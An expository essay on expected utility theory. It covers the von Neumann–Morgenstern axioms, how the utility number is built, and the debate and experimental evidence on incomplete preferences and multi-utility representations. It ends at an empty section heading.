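# Expected utility theory and the limits of a single utility number

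## What the expected utility theorem assumes and how it produces a number

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice between options whose results are uncertain. It assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome and ranks options by the probability-weighted average of their outcomes' utilities. Economists have often used the theory to predict what people do, while philosophers mostly treat it as an account of what people ought to do.

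The theory grew out of a puzzle about money. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli considered a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing, which is 10,000 ducats on average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* recounts his view that a rich man could sensibly buy the ticket for 9,000 ducats but a pauper could not. An extra ducat is worth less to someone who already has many, so a sensible buyer averages how much the prizes are worth to him rather than the number of ducats they pay.

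That leaves it unclear what this "worth" is, and why its average should matter more than, say, the worst that could happen. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern addressed both questions by starting from an agent's preferences between gambles rather than from a quantity of worth. They laid down a few conditions (axioms) on those preferences and proved that any agent who meets them ranks gambles as if by the expected value of one number attached to each outcome.

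### Outcomes, lotteries and preferences

An outcome is a final result, described in every respect the agent cares about. A lottery, or gamble, is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, where the probabilities add up to 1. A sure thing is a lottery that gives one outcome probability 1.

Lotteries can themselves be prizes. Mixing L with N in the proportion p means playing L with probability p and N otherwise, and the result, written pL + (1 − p)N, is also a lottery. In a three-outcome example from *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025), mixing the lottery (0.7, 0.3, 0) with the lottery (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), at 60% to 40%, gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). This arithmetic assumes that a two-stage gamble is the same lottery as a one-stage gamble with the same final chances, so an agent's preferences cannot reflect enjoyment of the suspense of a second draw. Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that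 they had no room at this level for a "specific utility of gambling".

The basic attitude is weak preference, written L ≿ M, which means that the agent regards L as at least as good as M. By definition, the agent strictly prefers L to M (L ≻ M) when L ≿ M but not M ≿ L, and is indifferent between them (L ∼ M) when both L ≿ M and M ≿ L. These definitions also allow for neither L ≿ M nor M ≿ L to hold.

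### The four axioms

For all lotteries L, M and N:

- *Completeness*: L ≿ M or M ≿ L. Of any two lotteries, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other.
- *Transitivity*: if L ≿ M and M ≿ N, then L ≿ N.
- *Continuity*: if L ≿ M and M ≿ N, then for some probability p, pL + (1 − p)N ∼ M. No outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough probability of it cannot be offset.
- *Independence*: for every p above 0 and up to 1, L ≿ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≿ pM + (1 − p)N. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, keeps their order.

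If there are finitely many options, completeness and transitivity are enough to number them from worst to best. These numbers carry no information beyond the order, so it makes no sense to average them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) compares an even gamble between options numbered 2 and 4 with an even gamble between options numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, which favors the first gamble. Renumbering the top option from 5 to 10 keeps the four options in the same order but changes the averages to 3 and 5, which favors the second. Getting numbers that can be meaningfully averaged requires knowing how the agent ranks gambles, and continuity and independence are conditions on those rankings.

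Most people accept the transitivity axiom without question, but it has critics. Warren Quinn imagined a man wired to a machine with a dial from 0 to 1,000. Each notch adds an imperceptible amount of electric shock and earns him $10,000, and he can never turn the dial back. It seems reasonable for him to prefer each setting to the one before it, and equally reasonable to prefer setting 0 to the agony of setting 1,000. Larry Temkin has argued that different features may matter when comparing different pairs, such as speed for cars A and B, safety for B and C, and beauty for A and C. John Broome replies that the desirability of a fully described option cannot depend on what it is compared with, and that if the comparison does change something for the agent, the change belongs in the description. But someone who may redescribe the outcomes whenever a cycle appears can make any pattern of choice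 transitive, so Broome's defence needs some limit on how finely one may divide outcomes. Without transitivity, no numerical scale can represent the preferences, because "greater than" is transitive for numbers. The more familiar defence of transitivity is that agents with cyclic preferences can lose money in a series of trades.

The usual test case for continuity is death. Many people deny that they would accept any probability of losing their life, however small, to gain $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. This example shows that people's ordinary behaviour fits the axiom better than what they say they would do, but not that someone who really refused every such risk would be irrational.

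The continuity axiom has several versions. Under von Neumann and Morgenstern's "Archimedean" version, if L ≻ M ≻ N, then L mixed with a small enough probability of N is still better than M, and N mixed with a small enough probability of L is still worse than M. In 1953, Israel Herstein and John Milnor used mixture continuity, under which a weak preference that holds for mixtures arbitrarily close to some proportion also holds at that proportion. *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* (2021) adds another version and proves that, given the other three axioms, any one of these versions is enough for the theorem.

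Independence is based on the idea that a gamble yields only one of its prizes. If the agent will get N with probability 1 − p whichever option she takes, then N gives her no reason to favour either, and she should choose by what happens in the remaining cases. The axiom needs its "if and only if". Some presentations, including the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, state only that L ≿ M implies the same preference between the mixtures, which is too weak. An agent facing two possible outcomes, good and bad, could be indifferent between all lotteries that give any chance of the good outcome, and prefer each of them to the bad outcome for certain. Her preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and the one-way version of independence, but no expected utility function fits them, since expected utility would have to rise with the chance of the good outcome. The other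 half of the axiom excludes her because she is indifferent between a half-and-half mixture of bad with good and a half-and-half mixture of good with good, so she would have to find bad at least as good as good, which she does not.

The theorem can now be put exactly. Let there be finitely many outcomes. An agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to real numbers, such that

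L ≿ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M),

where EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ) for a lottery L that gives the outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. Only one such function exists, apart from the freedom to choose the scale's zero and unit.

### Building the number

The proof gives a method for measuring utility. Li illustrates it with an agent who prefers a holiday in Paris (A) to one in Rome (B), and Rome to a remote village (C).

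Completeness and transitivity guarantee that a finite set of outcomes has a best and a worst member. We assign the best, A, a utility of 1 and the worst, C, a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between A and C, she is indifferent among all the outcomes, and each gets 0. Let G(p) be the gamble that gives A (Paris) with probability p and C (the village) otherwise.

Independence implies that she prefers a higher chance of Paris to a lower one. For example, it implies that she prefers G(0.8) to G(0.6). Since A ≻ C, mixing each with a 0.2 chance of C gives G(0.8) ≻ C. G(0.6) is equivalent to a ¾ chance of playing G(0.8) and a ¼ chance of the village, because 0.8 × ¾ = 0.6. Replacing the village in that mixture with G(0.8) gives G(0.8) itself. Since G(0.8) ≻ C, independence implies that this replacement is an improvement, so G(0.8) ≻ G(0.6). The same reasoning works for any pair of probabilities.

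Continuity guarantees that the agent is indifferent between Rome and G(p) at some p. Suppose that p = 0.7. Because higher chances of Paris are always better, this is the only such point, so she takes the gamble at 0.71 and Rome at 0.69. Rome's utility is then 0.7. The Archimedean version of continuity requires one more step. By completeness, she can compare Rome with the gamble at every probability, so the gambles divide into those better than Rome and those worse, with a boundary at, say, 0.7. If G(0.7) were strictly better than Rome, a gamble with a slightly higher chance of the village would also be better than Rome. But that gamble would fall below the boundary, where gambles are worse than Rome, which is a contradiction. A parallel argument shows that G(0.7) can't be strictly worse than Rome. Without completeness, there might be no single boundary, but a range of probabilities over which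 she neither has a preference nor is indifferent.

Independence also lets her compare gambles over all three places. Let X give Paris with probability 0.2, Rome with 0.5 and the village with 0.3. By independence, replacing Rome with its equivalent, G(0.7), makes X no better or worse. The 0.5 chance of Rome becomes a 0.35 chance of Paris and a 0.15 chance of the village, so X is as good as G(0.55). Let Y give Rome with probability 0.8 and the village with 0.2. The same replacement makes Y as good as G(0.56). A higher chance of Paris is better, so by transitivity Y ≻ X. The expected utilities give the same ranking: 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.55 for X, and 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.56 for Y.

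On this scale, a lottery's expected utility is the chance of the best outcome in the two-prize gamble that the agent finds equally good. The weighted sum is the ordinary arithmetic of compound chances, so averaging is justified without assuming that worth is something one can average. Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate".

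Li has formalised the whole argument in Lean 4, a proof assistant (a program that checks each inference in a proof), with the lemmas in essentially the order above. The continuity axiom in that formalisation needs a repair, because it also applies when the middle lottery M ties with the best lottery L, and in that case it contradicts independence. If L ≻ N and M is L itself, the axiom yields a mixture of L and N that is better than L, but independence implies that every such mixture is worse than L. Only an agent who is indifferent between all lotteries can satisfy the axioms as written. Requiring L ≻ M ≻ N, as the Archimedean version does, fixes this. A proof assistant checks that the conclusions follow from the axioms as entered, but a person still has to judge whether those axioms are the right ones.

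The continuity axiom, whose name causes some misunderstanding, concerns changes in probability, not changes in the outcomes. *A Note on the Continuity of Expected Utility Functions* (2023) points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's result alone does not determine whether u is a continuous function of the outcomes. For example, an agent can satisfy all four axioms even if her utility for money jumps at exactly $1,000, perhaps because that is the price of her ticket home.

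### Representing and requiring

The theorem, which is undisputed as mathematics, proves that if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, then a utility function exists whose expectation represents them. People often conclude from this that a rational agent must maximise expected utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Lyle Zynda, that conclusion needs two more premises. The first, about rationality, is that rational preferences must satisfy the axioms. The second, about psychology, is that an agent who can be represented as having certain utilities, and as preferring what maximises their expectation, really does have those utilities and prefer on that basis.

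The claim about rationality has to be judged axiom by axiom. Its defenders either call the axioms self-evident or try to derive them from something more basic, such as the idea that only consequences matter. William Feller set out another defence, which tries to bypass the axioms by using the laws of large numbers. Over many independent repetitions of a gamble, the average gain per trial is almost certain to come close to the expected value, so maximising expectation looks like good policy in the long run. It would be a mistake to rest the theory on this argument, for three reasons. People choose a career or a spouse only once or a few times. The trials may not be independent, since a failed course of antibiotics, for example, raises the odds that the next will fail. And "almost certain" is a statement about probabilities, so the argument needs a prior reason to act on what is very probable.

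Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that the utilities the theorem assigns need not describe anything in the agent's mind. They note that representing a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic does not make it one. In their stronger example, Sherlock Holmes starts out as a maximiser of expected utility. A blow to the head then gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty, but his preferences, understood as his dispositions to act, stay the same. He now wants Irene Adler in danger and is confident that a certain act would endanger her, yet he prefers the act that keeps her safe. His preferences still satisfy every axiom, so the theorem still assigns him his old utilities, which no longer describe anything in his mind. One could object that such a mind is impossible. Meacham and Weisberg reply that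 this objection adds an assumption linking preference to desire, which the theorem does not contain.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022) contrasts two views of utility. Formalists treat the utility function as just a convenient summary of preferences, while psychological realists think it measures something real, such as strength of desire. For a formalist, "maximise expected utility" gives no further advice to someone who satisfies the axioms, because she already does it. For a realist it is substantive advice, but the theorem does not support it, because an agent like the injured Holmes can satisfy the axioms while acting against everything he wants. Accepting all four axioms therefore does not show that agents do, or should, reason with the number.

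### The sure-thing principle and dominance

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given, but in most decisions nobody supplies them. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem that doesn't need them as inputs. His options are acts, which assign an outcome to each possible state of the world, and he derived both a utility function and a single probability function from preferences over acts. The theorem requires a very large set of acts, including, for every outcome, an act that produces it in every state. Duncan Luce and Patrick Suppes objected that one such act would have to produce total bliss for everyone even in states where a meteor has wiped out humanity.

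Savage's counterpart to independence is the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same outcome whenever some event does not occur, the preference between them depends only on their outcomes when it does. In the table below, E is the event, and X, Y, Z and W are outcomes.

| Act | If E occurs | If E does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| f | X | Z |
| g | Y | Z |
| f′ | X | W |
| g′ | Y | W |

The principle is that f ≿ g if and only if f′ ≿ g′, so replacing the shared Z with a shared W must not change the agent's preference. If E has a known probability p, f and g are X and Y mixed with Z in the same proportion, and f′ and g′ are the same mixtures with W in place of Z. The principle then follows from independence.

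Two weaker principles will matter once the single number is gone. One act *statewise dominates* another if its outcome is at least as good in every state and better in at least one state that has positive probability. One lottery *stochastically dominates* another if, for every outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of something at least as good, and for some outcome a higher chance. Suppose that a fair coin decides between these payments, and that the agent prefers more money to less:

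| Act | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| f | $11 | $5 |
| g | $10 | $5 |
| h | $5 | $11 |

Here f statewise dominates g. The act h does not, because on heads it pays $5 while g pays $10. But h stochastically dominates g, because both are certain to pay at least $5, both have an even chance of paying at least $10, and only h has a chance of paying $11. Statewise dominance implies stochastic dominance, but this example shows that the converse is false.

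Anyone who maximises expected utility respects both. With the three holidays, one can rewrite the expected utility of a lottery as

u(C) + [u(B) − u(C)] × (chance of B or better) + [u(A) − u(B)] × (chance of A).

Both differences in square brackets are positive, so raising either chance without lowering the other raises the total. The earlier result that G(0.8) ≻ G(0.6) is the simplest case, with only two prizes. But neither definition uses a utility, and an agent can respect dominance without having one.

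### Dropping an axiom

Part of the representation can survive when an axiom fails. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) cites a result of McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas that keeps transitivity and the two-way form of independence but needs neither completeness nor continuity. The agent's ranking still follows expected values, but these values are vectors rather than single numbers. Independence ties the ranking to expectations. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* notes that some version of independence is necessary for an option's value to be a probability-weighted sum of the values of its outcomes.

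The axioms do not always come apart cleanly. Mixture continuity and the Archimedean property are interchangeable for an agent who satisfies the other three axioms, but *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets* (2018) proves that the two together, with only weak assumptions about transitivity, force preferences to be complete. Whoever wants to give up completeness therefore has to choose which form of continuity to keep. With suitable choices of that kind, the results are these:

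| Axiom dropped | What remains | How it ranks lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A set of utility functions | L ≿ M exactly when every function in the set gives L at least as high an expected value |
| Continuity | A ranked list of numbers for each outcome | By the expected value of the first number, with later numbers used only to break ties |
| Independence | A scale without expectations | By one number per lottery, which need not be the average of its outcomes' utilities |

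## Why preferences may be incomplete

Von Neumann and Morgenstern used the completeness axiom but had doubts about it. They conceded that it might be more realistic to allow for someone who can say neither which of two options he prefers nor that they are equally desirable. Robert Aumann, who published a utility theory without the axiom in 1962, called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory. He wrote that other axioms also describe real people inaccurately, but that this one is hard to accept even as a standard of rationality.

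An agent has a *preferential gap* between two options, L and M, when it has no preference between them but is not indifferent either. In terms of weak preference, neither L ≿ M nor M ≿ L. A gap is easy to mistake for indifference, because in both cases the agent has no preference and might pick either option. The best-known argument that gaps exist relies on a difference between gaps and indifference that appears only when a third option is introduced.

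### The small-improvement argument

A student could become a lawyer or a clarinettist. She knows a good deal about both careers and prefers neither. The legal job then turns out to pay $1,000 a year more. She prefers the better-paid legal job to the original one, but the raise does not settle the matter, and she still does not prefer law to music. The two careers come from Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), and the raise comes from a similar case about law and philosophy by Ruth Chang. Calling the options Law, Law+ and Music, the argument runs:

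1. The student prefers neither Law nor Music to the other.
2. She prefers Law+ to Law.
3. She does not prefer Law+ to Music.
4. If she were indifferent between Law and Music, then, since she prefers Law+ to Law, she would prefer Law+ to Music.
5. So she is not indifferent between Law and Music, and there is a gap between them.

Step 4 uses transitivity. Suppose that Law+ ≻ Law and Law ∼ Music. Then Law+ ≿ Law and Law ≿ Music, so Law+ ≿ Music by transitivity. If Music ≿ Law+ also held, then Law ≿ Music and Music ≿ Law+ would give Law ≿ Law+, which contradicts Law+ ≻ Law. So Law+ ≻ Music.

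A small improvement to an option is a *sweetening*. Any sweetening, however small, turns indifference into a preference, but a gap can remain after one, in which case it is *insensitive to sweetening*. A larger improvement may still create a preference. If the legal job paid ten times as much, for example, the student might well prefer it.

Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024), in *Small amendment arguments*, show that the third option could also be a slightly worse legal career, Law−, instead of an improved one. If the student were indifferent between Law and Music, she would prefer Music to Law−, so if she doesn't, she is not indifferent. The argument works even when the agent is indifferent between the original option and the changed one. In their example, a music lover is indifferent between two Bob Dylan concerts and has no preference between the first concert and a performance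 of *Tristan und Isolde*. But she prefers the second concert, at which Dylan sang a particular song, to the opera. If indifference is transitive, she cannot be indifferent between the first concert and the opera.

They also prove that *Suzumura consistency*, a condition weaker than transitivity, is enough to guarantee a gap somewhere among the three options. It forbids any cycle of weak preferences that contains a strict preference. Suppose the student is indifferent between Law and Music. She cannot then weakly prefer Music to Law+, because Law ≿ Music ≿ Law+ ≻ Law would be a forbidden cycle. Nor does she prefer Law+ to Music, by step 3. So there is a gap either between Law and Music or between Law+ and Music.

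### Running the argument backwards

In *The argument from small improvement is a red herring*, Raleigh (2023) objects that one could just as well assume completeness and reject transitivity. Since the student prefers neither Law nor Music, completeness implies that she is indifferent between them. But she prefers Law+ to Law without preferring Law+ to Music, so her preferences are not transitive. Her three attitudes are inconsistent with completeness and transitivity together, and the argument gives no reason to reject completeness rather than transitivity.

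Some versions of the argument make the role of transitivity harder to see. Michael Messerli and Kevin Reuter assume that the two original options are equally good, substitute one for the other in step 3, and derive a contradiction, apparently by logic alone. Raleigh points out that logic allows us to substitute one name for another when both name the same thing, but two equally good careers are different things. The substitution therefore needs the further assumption that equally good options are interchangeable in every comparison, which already implies step 4.

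Defenders of transitivity usually argue that cyclic preferences expose people to money pumps, which are series of trades that leave them worse off. Raleigh notes that these arguments assume completeness, and a study of hard choices by Messerli and Reuter suggests that most people's judgements violate transitivity. Raleigh still has a weak intuition that transitivity is more central than completeness to our idea of rational choice.

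Van Hees and colleagues describe a student with complete preferences who is indifferent between Music and each of the legal careers but prefers Law+ to Law. Her strict preferences contain no cycle, and Music and Law+ are both best options because she weakly prefers each to every alternative. But her preferences violate Suzumura consistency, and this violation leaves her open to money pumps. A student whose preferences have gaps can satisfy Suzumura consistency. Van Hees and colleagues conclude that the pattern may be a problem for rational choice only if the student's preferences are complete.

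Raleigh is right that the student's preferences can be complete if indifference need not be transitive, but this does little to defend expected utility theory. No numerical scale fits the student's attitudes, whether we give up completeness or transitivity. Law and Music would need the same number because the student prefers neither, and so would Law+ (Law with an extra $1,000) and Music, but Law+ would need a higher number than Law. The only way to keep a single number is to deny that a rational person could have these attitudes. Intransitive indifference is also most believable when differences are too small to notice, as with Quinn's dial, whereas the student notices the $1,000 and cares about it.

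### Four explanations of the same pattern

Suppose that Law pays $100,000 a year and Law+ pays $101,000. What legal salary would make law exactly as good as music for the student? The explanations below differ on whether this question has an answer.

Raz explains this by arguing that the values are *incommensurable*. Law might be worse than music at salaries below $80,000 and better above $120,000, but in between neither is better and they are not equally good. More information or thought would not help, because there is no further fact about their ranking to find. On his view, the ranking of options by value is therefore incomplete. Applying this to preferences requires the further assumption that a rational agent's preferences follow her judgements of value.

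Chang agrees that neither career is better and that they are not equally good, but she thinks that they are still comparable and that they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being *on a par*. Completeness as defined here still fails, because if two options are on a par, neither is at least as good as the other. Raz and Chang can agree about every judgement of better, worse and equal, so sweetening cannot show which of them is right. They disagree about whether any comparison holds when none of those three does. This matters to Chang because incomparability seems to threaten the possibility of a rationally justified choice.

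John Broome's explanation is vagueness. "Better than" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does, and there may be many acceptable ways of making it precise. Each would give a different exact salary at which law and music are equally good. Three of them might be:

| Legal salary at which law equals music | Law ($100,000) | Law+ ($101,000) |
|---|---|---|
| $95,000 | Better than Music | Better than Music |
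| $100,000 | Equal to Music | Better than Music |
| $105,000 | Worse than Music | Worse than Music |

In every row, Law is better than Music, worse, or equally good. On one standard treatment of vagueness, a statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise. Completeness is then true, although it is indeterminate which complete ranking is right. On other treatments, the claim that Law is better than, worse than, or as good as Music is indeterminate when each of its parts is, so completeness does not clearly fail there either.

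The table also shows how vagueness would undermine the small-improvement argument. Steps 1 and 3 are never true in the same row. The $100,000 row is the only one in which neither career is better, and in that row Law+ is better than Music. The premises seem true together because it is easy to mistake "not clearly better" for "not better". Espinoza makes this kind of objection in *The small improvement argument* (2008), saying that the argument fails to distinguish incomparability from indeterminacy due to vagueness.

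The remaining possibility is that one row is correct and the student doesn't know which. Donald Regan argued that a fully rational person would never be justified in judging that neither of two options is better and that slightly improving one wouldn't change this. She should judge only that she is uncertain how they compare. On this view, the student's preferences are complete, but she doesn't know her own full ranking. This also explains why the raise helps so little. It reverses the ranking or breaks a tie only if the correct salary is at least $100,000 and below $101,000. But if she already knows the careers in detail, the missing fact must be about what she values, and it is less obvious that such a fact always exists.

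### How choices could separate a gap from indifference

If preference is just choice, as many economists assume, completeness is almost trivial, because someone who has to pick an option will pick one. Isaac Levi objected that this begs the question. Someone who picks one of two options may prefer it, be indifferent between them, or be unable to rank them, so a test for completeness needs more than one choice or more than two options.

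The most direct way to distinguish indifference from a gap in preferences is to add a small bonus to one option, then to the other instead. An indifferent agent takes whichever option has the bonus, while an agent with a gap may ignore it both times. The test cannot by itself rule out complete but intransitive preferences, and the bonus has to be large enough for people to notice.

Another test is to offer a delay at a small price, which an indifferent agent has no reason to pay. In an experiment by Danan and Ziegelmeyer, people postponed choices between gambles and sure amounts of money to a later session even when this cost a little. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) point out in *Difficult Decisions* that people may also delay because their preferences are unstable, they like to keep options open, or they expect to learn something. We would expect the last of these if the student had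 a complete ranking but did not know it.

Experimenters can also test for incomplete preferences by offering to let chance decide between two options. Someone who is indifferent might also accept, so the test needs a series of choices in which one option gets steadily better. A person should be indifferent at one point in the series at most, but can be unable to compare the options over a range of points. The main difficulty is that some people may prefer to randomise. If two bets win in opposite circumstances, for instance, tossing a coin between them removes the risk of picking the wrong one because of bad information.

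### Experiments with unknown odds

Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, gave students at Maastricht University 21 choices between two urns. Each urn held 100 red and black balls, and students won €15 if they drew a ball of their own colour. Urn A's mix was known and went from all red to all black in steps of five balls. Urn B's mix was unknown and stayed the same. Students could also pick a middle option, worded as being indifferent, which left the choice of urn to a fair random device. Anyone who treats Urn B as having a single probability of winning should pick this option at most once.

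The experiment had 55 participants, but the main analysis covers only the 35 who made no plainly inferior choice at either end of the series. Of these, 48% picked the middle option at least twice, usually in consecutive choices. In a control experiment, a sure €7.50 replaced Urn B, and 90% of the 40 students in the analysis picked the middle option at most once. Carelessness is therefore an unlikely explanation for the repeated middle choices in the main experiment, though the samples are small.

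A liking for randomisation could still explain the result. The published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019), therefore added a task that measured what people would pay to randomise. Among participants who showed the original pattern, about half behaved as if they had incomplete preferences, about a third as if they liked randomising, and the rest in a way that fitted both explanations. Since roughly half of all participants showed the pattern, only about a quarter of all participants gave evidence that specifically favours incomplete preferences.

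In a stricter test, Halevy and colleagues showed 218 students at the University of Toronto pairs of shapes and let them bet on which was larger, for a prize of 30 Canadian dollars. Students could back one shape or randomise between the bets. For each bet, they also stated what chance of winning the same prize in a lottery would be as good. They could state a range instead of a single figure. If the lottery's chance fell inside the range, a coin toss decided whether they got the lottery or the bet.

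Suppose a student states a range of 45% to 55% for both bets. At 54%, she accepts a coin toss between the left-hand bet and the lottery when she could have had the lottery for certain. She does the same for the right-hand bet. If her preferences are complete, each coin toss must be at least as good for her as the 54% lottery. If she also likes to hedge, an even mixture of the two coin tosses must be at least as good too. But one of the two bets is bound to win, so an even mixture of the bets has a 50% chance of winning. The mixture of coin tosses therefore has a 52% chance, halfway between 50% and 54%, which is worse than the 54% lottery for anyone who wants the money.

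Students randomised between the two bets in 63% of rounds. Of those rounds, 32% fitted indifference, 38% fitted complete preferences with a taste for hedging, and 30% fitted neither. Halevy and colleagues regard the 30% as a lower bound on incompleteness, since people with incomplete preferences can happen to make choices that fit complete ones. Raleigh's point applies here too, because the test assumes a form of transitivity and a taste for hedging as well as completeness, and any of these assumptions could be false. The best reason to think completeness is the false one is that a simple model without it fits the typical answers better. In that model, the student has a range of probabilities for each shape being larger, and the ranges for the two bets mirror each other around 50%, so their four bounds average 50%. In about half of the rounds in which students gave a range, the average of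 their four stated bounds was within one percentage point of that.

The experiment's comparison of squares with rectangles separates gaps from indifference especially well. Students saw a pair of squares and a pair of rectangles with almost the same areas, and they were about equally good at finding the larger shape in each pair. For the squares, which they could compare by a single side, they gave exactly 50% for both bets half of the time and at least one range 32% of the time. For the rectangles, which differed in both height and width, those figures were 18% and 54%. Having to weigh two dimensions against each other seems to produce gaps in place of indifference.

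### Experiments that ask people directly

Participants in the urn and shape experiments all wanted more money and were unsure only of the odds, whereas the student is unsure what she values. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) tried to find out which kind of uncertainty matters more. They recruited 639 people online to compare gambles whose payments depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. For example, one gamble paid $11 for a verb and $9 otherwise, and another paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise. In each of 50 comparisons, participants could rank either gamble higher, rank them the same, or answer that they didn't know how they ranked them. An algorithm used their rankings to predict which of two other gambles they would choose, and the researchers paid them based on that prediction. The algorithm ignored every "don't know", so participants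 had a reason to give that answer when a ranking would have been misleading.

Thirty-nine percent of participants answered "don't know" at least once, but these answers made up only about 3% of all comparisons. Participants distinguished not knowing from being indifferent. When they compared a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. They also answered "don't know" more often when the gambles' payments were very different, and expressed indifference more often when the payments were similar.

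Uncertainty about the odds did little to explain these gaps. Among participants who were sure how likely a verb was, 36% reported at least one gap, compared with 43% of those who were unsure. When Nielsen and Rigotti gave about 300 new participants exact probabilities, 37% still reported at least one. They conclude that the gaps came mostly from imprecise attitudes to risk. This seems to conflict with Cettolin and Riedl's control experiment, in which randomising nearly disappeared when participants knew the odds. The results may be compatible, though, because gaps in 3% of comparisons would amount to fewer than one in a series of 21 choices.

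Someone who has a complete ranking but doesn't know what it is would also answer "I don't know". To check that people used this answer properly, Nielsen and Rigotti hid some of the payments from 200 further participants, and the share who gave it at least once rose to 76%. This shows that people say they don't know when they lack information, which is evidence that they understood the question, but not that their other "I don't know" answers reflected gaps in their preferences. Halevy and colleagues add that the payment scheme does not strictly guarantee honest answers and cannot record a preference for randomising.

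Nielsen and Rigotti also had participants make the same comparisons without the option of indifference or "don't know". People reversed 14% of the strict preferences they had stated, and 95% of participants did so at least once, which Nielsen and Rigotti interpret as incompleteness that people had not reported. The 95% figure adds little, because random slips at a 14% rate over 40 or so comparisons would lead nearly everyone to reverse at least one preference. Reversals were most common in the questions where other people reported gaps in their preferences, which is better evidence, although people would also make more mistakes on hard questions.

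Beresteanu and Rigotti (2021), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, look for incomplete preferences outside the laboratory, in voting data from two 2018 races for the Ohio Supreme Court. The ballot did not show the candidates' parties, and the order of names differed between precincts. More than 20% of those who turned out in the county they studied left these races blank. The order of names is unlikely to be related to what voters want, so if it changes how they vote, some of them must have had no settled preference between the candidates. Exactly indifferent voters would also be swayed by the order, but Beresteanu and Rigotti assume that exact indifference almost never happens.

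## Representing incomplete preferences with a set of utility functions

An agent with preferential gaps can still satisfy transitivity, independence and some form of continuity. Suppose the traveller who prefers Paris to Rome and Rome to the remote village compares Rome with G(p), a gamble that gives Paris with probability p and the village otherwise. She prefers Rome when p is at most 0.4, prefers the gamble when p is at least 0.7, and has a gap at every probability in between. She is never indifferent between Rome and the gamble, so we cannot use the probability at which she is indifferent to assign Rome a utility, as we usually would.

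### A function that works in one direction

In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) looked for a single function that still respects such an agent's preferences. With finitely many outcomes there is always a function u such that

- if L ≻ M, then EU(L) > EU(M);
- if L ∼ M, then EU(L) = EU(M).

Both conditions also hold in reverse for an agent with complete preferences, but not for the traveller. If Paris is worth 1 and the village 0, any value for Rome strictly between 0.4 and 0.7 satisfies both conditions. A value of exactly 0.4 does not, because it would give Rome the same utility as G(0.4), and she prefers Rome.

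Suppose we choose 0.55 as Rome's utility. The function then ranks Rome above G(0.5), although the traveller prefers neither. A different traveller, whose preferences are complete and who is indifferent between Rome and G(0.55), would have the same utility function. Someone who knew only the function could not tell which traveller it described. The function is still useful because if an option maximises expected utility, the first traveller does not prefer any other available option to it. Any option she preferred would have a higher expected utility.

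Aumann assumed only a weak form of continuity: if every mixture of L with M is better than N, however small the share of L, then N is not better than M. This was too weak for one of the paper's theorems. In a correction, Aumann (1964) withdrew the theorem as stated and showed that it holds under a stronger continuity condition, or if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences.

### The multi-utility theorem

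Two functions are enough to define the traveller's preferences. Both give Paris 1 and the village 0, but one gives Rome 0.4 and the other gives it 0.7. She weakly prefers lottery A to lottery B exactly when both functions give A at least as high an expected value as B.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had already suggested that utility without completeness might consist of several numbers, but they did not develop the idea. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001) proved the general result in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, which appeared in a journal in 2004. For finitely many outcomes, it says that an agent's preferences satisfy transitivity, the two-way form of independence and mixture continuity if and only if there is a set U of utility functions such that

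L ≿ M exactly when EUᵤ(L) ≥ EUᵤ(M) for every u in U,

where EUᵤ is the expected value calculated with u. This is a *multi-utility representation*. The theorem also needs the agent to regard every lottery as at least as good as itself, which used to follow from completeness.

The agent is indifferent between L and M if every function in the set gives them equal expected values. She prefers L if every function gives it at least as high an expected value as M and some function gives it a higher one. She has a gap if some function gives L a higher expected value than M and another gives M a higher expected value than L.

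Dubra and colleagues' theorem also covers some infinite sets of prizes, such as all sums of money from $0 to $1,000. *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory* (Hara, Ok and Riella, 2015) states this version, which requires the prizes to form a compact metric space and preferences to satisfy a stronger form of continuity. If one sequence of lotteries converges to L and another to M, and each lottery in the first is at least as good as its counterpart in the second, then L must be at least as good as M. Under these conditions, every utility function in the set is continuous in the prizes, so none jumps at a particular sum.

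### An interval in place of a point

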